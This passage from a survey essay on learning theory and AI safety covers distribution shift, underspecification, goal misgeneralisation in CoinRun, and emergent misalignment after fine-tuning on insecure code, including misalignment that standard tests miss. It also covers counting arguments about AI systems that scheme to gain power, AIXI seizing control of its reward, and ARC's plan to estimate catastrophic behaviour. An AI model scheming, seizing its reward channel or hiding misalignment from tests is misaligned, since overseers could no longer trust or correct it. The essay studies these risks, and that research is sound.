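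Simon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that experiments are precise and easy to run. They accept that theory is far from explaining a whole language model, but expect "local theories" of its parts to be useful sooner. They argue that if a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, models need to be studied at several levels, as living things are in physics, biology and psychology. They expect AI systems to help with the research, but think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee those systems.

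### What the critics say

*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response on LessWrong, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had found first. It considers the transfer of hyperparameters from small to large networks the theory's best practical result, but says engineers could have reached similar rules by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer reports hearing from deep learning engineers that the academic theory has not been useful for large language models.

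Another objection in the review concerns the theory's scope. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely agree, and leave this work to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. The disagreement is partly about whether a theory of averages counts as a theory of deep learning. Either way, an accurate law for a network's average loss is not enough to predict how the network will treat a particular input.

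A commenter on the review suggests instead that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about frontier models, the missing complexity may be in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to calculate that similarity from the tasks' loss functions alone. Such a calculation would help predict what a model learns about one task from training on another.

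The reviewer replies that the random-label experiment of 2016 had already shown that a theory must refer to what the network is learning. The reviewer adds that data cannot be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any dataset, and doubts that an adequate explanation must exist at all. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of learning, and the work on language exponents supports them. The formula γ/(2β) contains only statistics of the text, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which cannot learn quickly enough from the context that the data make usable.

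## Behaviour outside the training distribution

Most theories of generalisation explain why error is low on new inputs from the same source as the training data. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its inputs don't all come from that source. Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating a person and makes mistakes in 1% of the situations the person gets into. Its first mistake takes the car somewhere the person never went, where the 1% figure no longer applies. If it never recovers, it will spend on average about 37 of the first 100 steps off course, and about 900 of the first 1,000. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

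One remedy is to keep training the network on the situations its own actions lead to. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that this online training limits only the average error, so a single disastrous mistake remains possible.

### A bound for two sources

Distribution shift means that the training inputs come from one source, S, and the inputs met in use from another, T. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the classical bound for this situation in 2010. Write R_S(h) and R_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the two sources. Every h in a class H satisfies

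R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + J

D = max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

J = min over h* in H of [R_S(h*) + R_T(h*)]

D measures how much the sources differ, as far as classifiers in H can detect. It is the largest change, from one source to the other, in how often two classifiers in H disagree. J is small if some classifier does well on both sources.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains the minimum in J. When h errs on an input from T, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on S by at most D. On S, they can disagree only if at least one of them errs, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

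D cannot be estimated from training data alone. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the learner sees only four-bit strings that begin with 0. Suppose H contains two rules, "the label is the first bit" and "the label is always 0". If the strings from T also begin with 0, the rules always agree and D is 0, but if they begin with 1, the rules always disagree and D is 1. The training data are the same in both cases. Unlabelled strings from T would be enough to estimate D, but J also depends on their labels. J is 0 if every string follows the first rule and ½ if only half of them do.

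The bound is also of little use for large networks. A class flexible enough to fit random labels contains pairs of networks that agree on S and disagree on almost any T that looks different, so D is close to 1. For an agent, T also depends on the policy it has learned, and nobody can sample from T until the agent acts.

### Underspecification

In the string example, two rules have the same test error but behave differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that ordinary training procedures have this problem. The paper calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

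They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying only the seed and the starting values of the fine-tuning. They tested every copy on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

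| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in average accuracy shows that the networks perform badly under the shift, while the spread in accuracy between copies is the evidence of underspecification. For ResNet-50, this spread is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. Accuracy on the standard test hardly predicted which copies would do well on corrupted images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

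Other applications gave similar results. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Language models fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences are similar all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but the correlation between their associations of jobs with gender and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

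Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, for example in epidemic models. Early in an epidemic, case numbers determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does a transmission rate of 0.6 per day with a period of two and a half days. In the standard model, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 6% in the second.

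D'Amour and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with random features, trained to the smallest-norm solution. Two such networks can have indistinguishable test error, yet a small shift of the inputs chosen to harm one network triples its error and barely affects the other's.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity in what agents pursue. After a distribution shift, an agent may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but act as if it were pursuing something other than the training reward, which is goal misgeneralisation. To tell these cases apart, they asked whether the agent's path was more probable for an optimiser of some reward or for an arbitrary policy. In a grid world small enough for this calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent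 that headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get it reliably. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

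The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore generalised differently from the same training. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

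Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A simple inequality partly explains this. If a fraction p of the training levels come from T, the failure rate on T is at most the overall failure rate divided by p. With p = 0.02 and an overall failure rate of 0.1%, the bound is 5%. This guarantee doesn't involve D, but the designers must know in advance what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found coins further left, which the inequality doesn't cover because none had appeared there in training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels without reward information, which is like having unlabelled examples from T.

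### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much less expected change in behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

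According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching, did not cause emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four model families tested. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It also occurred in models without safety training, so it cannot merely be the loss of that training.

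On Wang and colleagues' test questions, about 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed that such tests can miss misalignment that remains. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string. Even training on 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment on prompts with code-related cues. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the teaching examples also gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

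Superficial features of the data can also mislead experimenters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with bad financial advice and seemed to reverse it with only 40 examples of good advice. The model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the experimenters equalised the lengths, the model no longer resisted.

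### Why the broad solution wins

A model could fit Betley's data by writing insecure code and changing nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained models to find this narrow solution by penalising changes in behaviour on other topics. The broad solution, which does change behaviour on other topics, reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a given size of weight change, and random changes to the weights damaged it less.

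In a linear model, the broad solution can require a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one. Suppose that a model's tendency to give harmful answers is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 3 on every request, and the second is 1 on requests for code and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning must raise the tendency by 10 on requests for code, which have the features (3, 1). The smallest change in the weights that does this is (3, 1), with a norm of about 3.2, and it also raises the tendency by 9 on requests unrelated to code. The narrow change, (0, 10), has a norm of 10. Adding benign examples without code rules out the broad change and leaves the narrow one, which makes the model harmful only when the prompt contains a cue for code. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result.

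In this example, the change on a new request is proportional to its similarity to the training requests, as in a kernel method. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured a similarity of this kind in real models before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, it calculated the distance between the model's internal representation of the prompt and the average representation of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

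These correlations come from groups of up to 20 prompts and from the best-performing layer. Three of the four datasets were also closest to the most open-ended prompts. A language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. Still, the result makes the phenomenon look more like ordinary generalisation from similar inputs.

The optimiser's contribution is less clear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset and found no run that clearly reduced broad misalignment without fitting the data less well. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the bias of fine-tuning exactly, but only for diagonal linear networks, a very simple model.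 In these networks, the relative scale of the starting weights helps determine whether fine-tuning keeps the existing features or selects a few new ones.

These studies use the theories of simplicity and flatness loosely. Soligo and colleagues measured norm and robustness only after training both solutions, so they did not predict from theory which one training would favour. Their measure of robustness resembles flatness, which does not reliably predict generalisation. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", because reinforcement learning produces it from a single score per answer. This is an argument about description length, which they did not measure. That length must also be measured relative to the pretrained model, whereas theories of architectural simplicity start from random weights.

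### Counting arguments

Some researchers try to infer the likely goals of an advanced AI system by counting the goals it could have. Joe Carlsmith discusses such an argument in a 2023 report on AI systems that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training to gain power later. According to the argument, very many long-term goals would give a capable system a reason to scheme, while few goals match what its designers intended. If all these goals fit the training data, a system that does well in training seems more likely to have a goal that gives it a reason to scheme.

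In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. A function of seven binary inputs has 128 outputs. If 64 of them are known, 2⁶⁴ functions fit, and only about five in a trillion of those get more than 90% of the remaining outputs right. Yet networks trained on simple functions of this kind generalise well. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network contains a separate goal that one could replace without changing the network's behaviour in training.

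Evan Hubinger, who had defended a version of the counting argument, answered that it should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. Simple functions then get more weight, and the count correctly predicts generalisation. Theory partly supports this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that functions computable by narrow networks occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space, but leaves open whether the same holds for all short programs.

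The number of possible goals may no longer matter once goals have weights. A schemer can be modelled as a goal plus a routine of b bits that works out what training rewards and does it to further that goal. In a prefix code, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so all schemers together have a weight of at most 2^(−b). If the intended goal takes a bits, its weight is 2^(−a). With a = 100 and b = 80, schemers could be up to about a million times as probable as the intended goal, but with a = 80 and b = 100, the intended goal is at least a million times as probable as schemers. Nobody knows a or b for a real network. Nobody knows whether program length is the right measure either, since networks struggle with parity even though a short program can compute it.

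Belrose and Pope are right that an unweighted count of the functions that fit the training data predicts nothing about which one a network will learn. But networks' success on held-out data doesn't show which goal they learned either. That data comes from the same distribution as the training data, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour on that distribution have the same test error, however heavily each is weighted in the count. CoinRun agents did well on new levels similar to those they were trained on, but ran past the coin when it was moved. AISI's agenda argues that inductive biases, rather than training loss, determine how a model behaves on new distributions. Generalisation theory therefore gives grounds to reject the simplest counting argument, but it cannot yet predict which goal a network will learn when several fit the training data.

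### Studying data, structure and generalisation together

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that filling this gap requires a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. Several of them work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. They point out that most methods for making language models behave well, such as training on human preferences, work by changing the data. So developers control internal structure only indirectly, and two networks with equal training performance may compute their outputs in different ways.

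They also argue that training data may fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the data single it out. Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner with limited data can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one, and the simple solution may be misaligned. A long specification of human values, full of exceptions, could allow many such shortcuts.

This is a possible mechanism rather than a forecast, since it assumes that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner. The prediction also assumes independent examples, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that a theory for agents must allow the learner to influence its own data. Simplicity can also help, as in Carroll's regression experiments, which the paper cites in support, where the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems.

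They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough, and they reply that engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed steam engines to extreme pressures. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

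Research on emergent misalignment is an early test of whether internal structure helps predict behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Monitoring it sometimes detected a problem before their test questions did. Li and colleagues took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. Internal measurements can therefore provide useful warnings, but a measurement that works for models trained on one dataset may be misleading for models trained on another.

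## Doing agent theory without a theory of the learner

Agent theorists can make some progress without a theory of deep learning. They can study an ideal agent and argue that real ones will resemble it, or prove theorems about any learner that meets some requirement. They can also build a different kind of learner that they can prove results about, or analyse a network after training. Each approach needs its own link between the mathematics and the system that actually runs.

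### Modelling and implementation

In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes two purposes of agent theory. Some researchers want an abstract model of very capable agents to draw conclusions about safety from. Others want to develop their theory until someone can turn it into code. Wyeth mostly builds models, but he admits he mixed up the two purposes in an earlier essay.

A commenter on the essay sees a spectrum instead of two camps, and describes four points along it:

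| Subject of the theorems | Relation to the system that runs |
|---|---|
| The exact algorithm | Identical, so formal verification can check the code itself |
| An algorithm that is feasible in theory but can't compete with other designs | Very close, with good arguments that the differences don't affect safety |
| An idealised algorithm | Loosely inspired by it, as DeepMind's Atari system was by Q-learning with a table |
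| An infeasible ideal such as AIXI | Little direct resemblance, but some reason to expect similar properties |

In the example with states A and B, Q-learning diverges once the two states share a weight. This shows how easily an algorithm can lose a guarantee that holds for the idealised algorithm that inspired it.

Besides closeness to the code, the commenter cares about the evidence for the formal statement, which can range from a full proof to repeated failures to refute it. The commenter also cares whether the assumptions are justified, since a flawless proof doesn't help if it assumes away the hard part of the problem. For safety, the commenter wants theorems as close to the real code as possible, but still values distant models as a fallback and as a way to demonstrate threats and compare research programmes. One reply says it is unrealistic to expect anything closer to the code than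 the bottom two rows.

### Warnings from an ideal agent

AIXI chooses its actions to maximise future reward, and Wyeth infers that it would probably seize control of whatever delivers the reward. To illustrate, suppose the intended task earns 0.6 per step and control of the reward signal earns 1. An attempt to gain control takes 100 steps without reward, succeeds with probability p, and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Over H steps, the expected reward is p · (H − 100) for the attempt and 0.6 · H for the task. With H = 1,000, the attempt is better if p is above two thirds. With H = 200, p would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible, so the agent sticks to its task. The conclusion therefore requires an agent that plans far ahead, can predict how the attempt would go, and selects actions by their expected reward.

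Trained networks may not meet the last condition. As Wyeth points out, standard reinforcement learning uses reward during training, and afterwards the network carries out the behaviour it has learned. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin that had been their only source of reward, so anyone who predicted their behaviour from the reward would have been wrong. AIXI's conclusions apply to a network if training has produced something that plans for reward, and nobody can yet predict from theory when training will do this.

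Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan won't work. If someone claims that a reward scheme would make any sufficiently capable agent safe, one ideal agent that defeats the scheme refutes the claim. The scheme might still work for a particular network because of that network's limits or biases, but the scheme's designers would then have to know what those are. Wyeth thinks one needs a model that remains accurate through vast increases in intelligence to conclude that a plan will work. This is why he likes models such as AIXI, which describe the limit of those increases, although they leave out the starting conditions.

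Altair goes further and sees no use for experiments in his own work. He thinks people already know the rules that govern AI systems and lack only an understanding of their consequences, and that existing models don't display the phenomenon he studies. A commenter on his LessWrong essay objects that humans and current language models both behave partly like agents, and sees no reason to trust a theory about the first powerful AI systems if it makes no predictions about either. The commenter also argues that the famous cases of pure mathematics proving useful are a biased sample, since people forget the rest. Another commenter answers that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Turing machines and information theory came largely from reasoning. That is a fair defence of theory in general, but theorems about AIXI can't settle the empirical question of how closely a given network resembles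 an agent.

### Requirements that any learner could meet

Theorists can also specify what a learner must achieve without specifying how it works, usually by requiring a regret bound. A learner's regret after T steps is the total reward of the best policy in some comparison class minus the learner's own total. A regret bound limits this difference in every environment of a stated kind. If the bound grows more slowly than T, average regret per step goes to zero.

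Suppose a learner hears 1,000 forecasters predict each day whether it will rain. If one of them is always right, the learner can follow the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters drop out, so it makes at most nine mistakes, however many days pass. If no forecaster is perfect, the learner can pick one at random each day, with weights that shrink as a forecaster's mistakes add up. With suitable weights, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

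√( (T/2) · ln 1000 )

This is about 186 over 10,000 days, or 1.9% of them, and about 1,860 over a million days, or 0.19%. The bound requires no assumption about the weather.

Theorists can use such a bound without knowing how the learner works. For example, two players might repeatedly play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If each player's regret after T rounds is at most R, and both then play their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2R/T per round by switching to another strategy. With R = 186 and T = 10,000, that limit is about 0.037. This holds whether the players are tables, neural networks or people. A regret bound therefore meets the earlier tests of a layer by providing a specification, a limit on failure and a way to combine components.

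Other results concern what a successful learner must contain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret across tasks must have a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. A simple bet shows how performance can reveal a prediction. An agent chooses between a sure payment c and a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, which has probability q. The best rule is to take the ticket whenever c is below q. If the agent switches at q′ instead, its average regret over all values of c between 0 and 1 is (q − q′)²/2. An average regret of at most 0.005 therefore means that the switching point is within 0.1 of the true probability. An observer can infer a fairly accurate prediction from the agent's choices, but not how the agent stores it.

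These theorems apply to a deep network only if it has low regret, and nobody has proved a useful regret bound for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. Some environments allow no such bound for any learner, such as Hutter's pair of worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. Limited memory can also keep regret from vanishing. If a sequence repeats the same million random bits forever, a learner that can store only 1,000 of them will predict about half of the others wrongly on every pass.

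The commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests ways to use a heuristic, such as a trained network, without a regret bound for it. Researchers could conjecture that it has the required property and test the conjecture. They could also place it inside an algorithm that is safe whatever the heuristic does. For instance, the algorithm might require the heuristic to supply a formal certificate with each suggestion, much as a satisfiability solver can print a proof. A weaker guarantee would be that the whole system never does worse than a simple fixed policy, such as doing nothing. A more speculative idea is to prove safety for heuristics that look random to a limited observer. Such a proof would be some evidence about a real network even if the network didn't fit the definition. All of these require someone to write down the property that matters, which is difficult for the tasks people use machine learning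 for.

### A learner that comes with proofs

Wyeth counts the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy among those who hope to implement their theory. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to build a theory of agents out of results such as regret bounds. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the agenda should eventually let researchers rigorously analyse threats from unaligned agents and prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that an alignment method works. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a candidate method called Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical protocol meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

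The protocol builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. For example, a hypothesis could specify that every second symbol of a sequence is 0 and leave the others open. This lets a learner exploit a regularity in a world too complicated for it to model completely. Another part of the agenda deals with irreversible mistakes. In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for a learner that can hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids such mistakes, but the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

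Until 2026 the agenda's models were either very simple, like this one, or infeasible to run, like AIXI. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, tries to narrow that gap for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. She wants a predictor that runs efficiently, has a strong proven limit on its mistakes, and becomes almost perfect on rich classes of deterministic sequences. Solomonoff's predictor meets all of these requirements except efficiency. Deep learning is efficient and seems to do well on rich classes in practice, but has no comparable proofs. Some efficient statistical methods do have proofs, but often the only deterministic sequences they learn are periodic.

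Kosoy replaces Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, with measures that a computer can work with. One is the number of pieces that the compression method LZ77 splits a sequence into. LZ77 reads the sequence from the left, and each piece is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that also appears starting from an earlier position. The sequence abababab splits into a, b and ababab, and continuing the pattern for a million symbols adds no pieces.

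Her predictor finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and predicts the symbol that most often followed it. After abcabcabdab, the current piece is ab. It has occurred three times before, followed by c, c and d, so the prediction is c. If the next symbol is d, only the last of the three occurrences still matches.

The proof works like the argument about the forecasters. Every mistake within a piece eliminates at least half the voters. There are fewer than n voters at the start, where n is the length of the sequence, and at least one survives to the end because the piece is a copy of an earlier stretch. This allows at most log₂ n mistakes per piece, plus one on its first symbol. For m pieces,

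mistakes ≤ m · (1 + log₂ n)

The Fibonacci word is a good test case. Its first two stages are 0 and 01, and each later stage is the previous stage followed by the one before it, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. It never settles into a repeating cycle, yet its first million symbols form only about 30 pieces, so the predictor makes at most about 630 mistakes on them. The predictor also needs little memory, because storing a length and a position for each piece takes about 1,200 bits. A predictor that Meir Feder and colleagues published in 1992 has a bound of the order of n/√(log₂ n), which is about 220,000 for a million symbols, ignoring constant factors. That bound also covers only the mistakes beyond those made by the best predictor that looks at a fixed number of recent symbols.

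Two sequels extend the method to sequences whose regularity is harder to see. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…, the symbol at position t is 1 exactly when t has an odd number of 1s in binary. Random networks very rarely compute this parity function, but a two-state machine can compute it from the digits of t. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient predictor for sequences that a small machine can compute by reading the digits of each position from right to left. It also defines a broader measure that allows copying between regularly spaced symbols, such as every third one. The predictor for this measure makes few mistakes, but there is no useful limit on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) narrows the measure again and obtains bounds on both mistakes and memory that are nearly proportional to the complexity. Kosoy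 leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

These predictors are still far from competing with deep learning. A short program can compute the binary digits of π, but the digits appear to contain no more repetition than random ones. A million of them would form about 50,000 pieces, and the bound would then allow more than a million mistakes. Noise also weakens the bound. If 1% of the symbols in a simple binary pattern are flipped at random, the bound allows errors on about 8% of symbols even in very long sequences, while a predictor given the pattern errs on 1%. Text contains many unpredictable choices, and an agent must act as well as predict. The complexity measures may be useful sooner for describing what networks learn easily, and experiments could test that description.

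### Estimating what a trained network will do

Another approach is to work out a trained network's behaviour from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a plan to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically and then train the model to lower that estimate.

Ordinary testing can't estimate the probability of very rare behaviour. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. A calculation from the weights can sometimes give the probability without anyone observing a failure. Suppose a model fails when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 30, where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, so it exceeds 30 with a probability of about one in a billion.

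ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that every architecture has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. For fully connected networks, ARC reports an algorithm that estimates the average output over Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The calculation is easy for one rectified unit whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.40 · s, whereas an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06 · s. In later layers the inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent, so the algorithm tracks their cumulants (the mean, the variance and further numbers that describe a distribution's shape) from one layer to the next.

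"Mechanistic" has no exact definition yet, but the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling would estimate an average score of 0.04 for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that the scores balance and are unrelated to one another. It would then count only the observed surplus of 40 and estimate an average of 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

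This kind of estimate can be badly wrong if its presumption is false, and the presumption usually will be false for trained networks, because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes that every such failure has a reason, which one could supply to the estimator as advice. But the researcher concedes that they don't fully understand any non-trivial example. The structure may also be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. This plan does depend on understanding training, although ARC would only need to follow one run, not predict runs in advance.

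Real inputs raise a further difficulty, since no one can calculate from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn that from samples, because nothing has shaped the world to look good to testers in the way that training may have shaped the model. Someone must also define which outcomes count as good, and the researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Even if everything worked, the result would be an estimate based on heuristic assumptions, not a proven limit on failure.

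### Which theory to work on first

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2023 essay, argues that theorists should study neural networks instead of agents in general. The "sharp left turn" is the feared moment when AI systems become much more capable and safety methods found by trial and error stop working. According to the essay, the more researchers assume about future systems, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely they are to assume something false. Much of agent foundations assumes only that future systems will maximise expected utility, which the essay considers too little to work with. In its view, the assumption that they will be neural networks is more productive and arguably safer. A science of deep learning could also address which goal a network acquires in training, though not which goal it ought to have.

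One of the essay's examples is the theory that networks learn discrete skills in order of usefulness. If it is true, a small "core of intelligence" is unlikely to appear late in training, because the network would have learned it earlier. But the corrected Chinchilla exponents don't fit the theory's prediction, so this is weak reassurance. A commenter separately argues that an aligned network might one day write a successor that isn't a neural network, and human values would have to survive that step as well.

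Jeremy Gillen doubts that research on inductive bias will reach questions about goals, because too many layers of abstraction lie between them. A perfect understanding of transistors would be little help in working out the rules of Tetris. Garrett Baker, who hopes to use singular learning theory to understand values, replied that his problem involves crossing only one layer. He would start from a theory of how a network's structure, the geometry of its loss and its rewards determine its goals. He counts seven layers between transistors and Tetris, which took about 50 years to cross, so one layer might take seven years. He calls this arithmetic crude, and it leaves out the time needed to develop the theory he would start from, which doesn't exist yet.

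Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main centre of agent foundations, thinks the missing theory is broader than a theory of deep learning. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that AI researchers once tried to understand cognition and have mostly given up. He thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than humans are quite dim without a science of artificial minds, but he expects such a science to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe. There is some support for this expectation in Simon and colleagues' work, which lists less trial-and-error tuning among the expected benefits of a theory.

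Soares also thinks regulators couldn't tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science. Even with a mature science, the theory would have to work the first time an AI had a real opportunity to take power, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests and still fails near the speed of light. He concludes that capabilities research should stop and that humanity should look for other routes to a good future. Some commenters reject his history because early theories of cognition had no working systems to test them on. One points out that the Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft by building better gliders and collecting their own data when the published figures proved wrong.

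Some organisations support several of these approaches. AISI has its own learning theory agenda and also helped to fund Kosoy's first paper on sequence prediction. In June 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) described Sequent, an organisation that wants principled reasons to expect that alignment seen in training or testing will carry over to situations nobody can easily control. Its planned work includes learning theory and heuristic arguments of the kind ARC studies.
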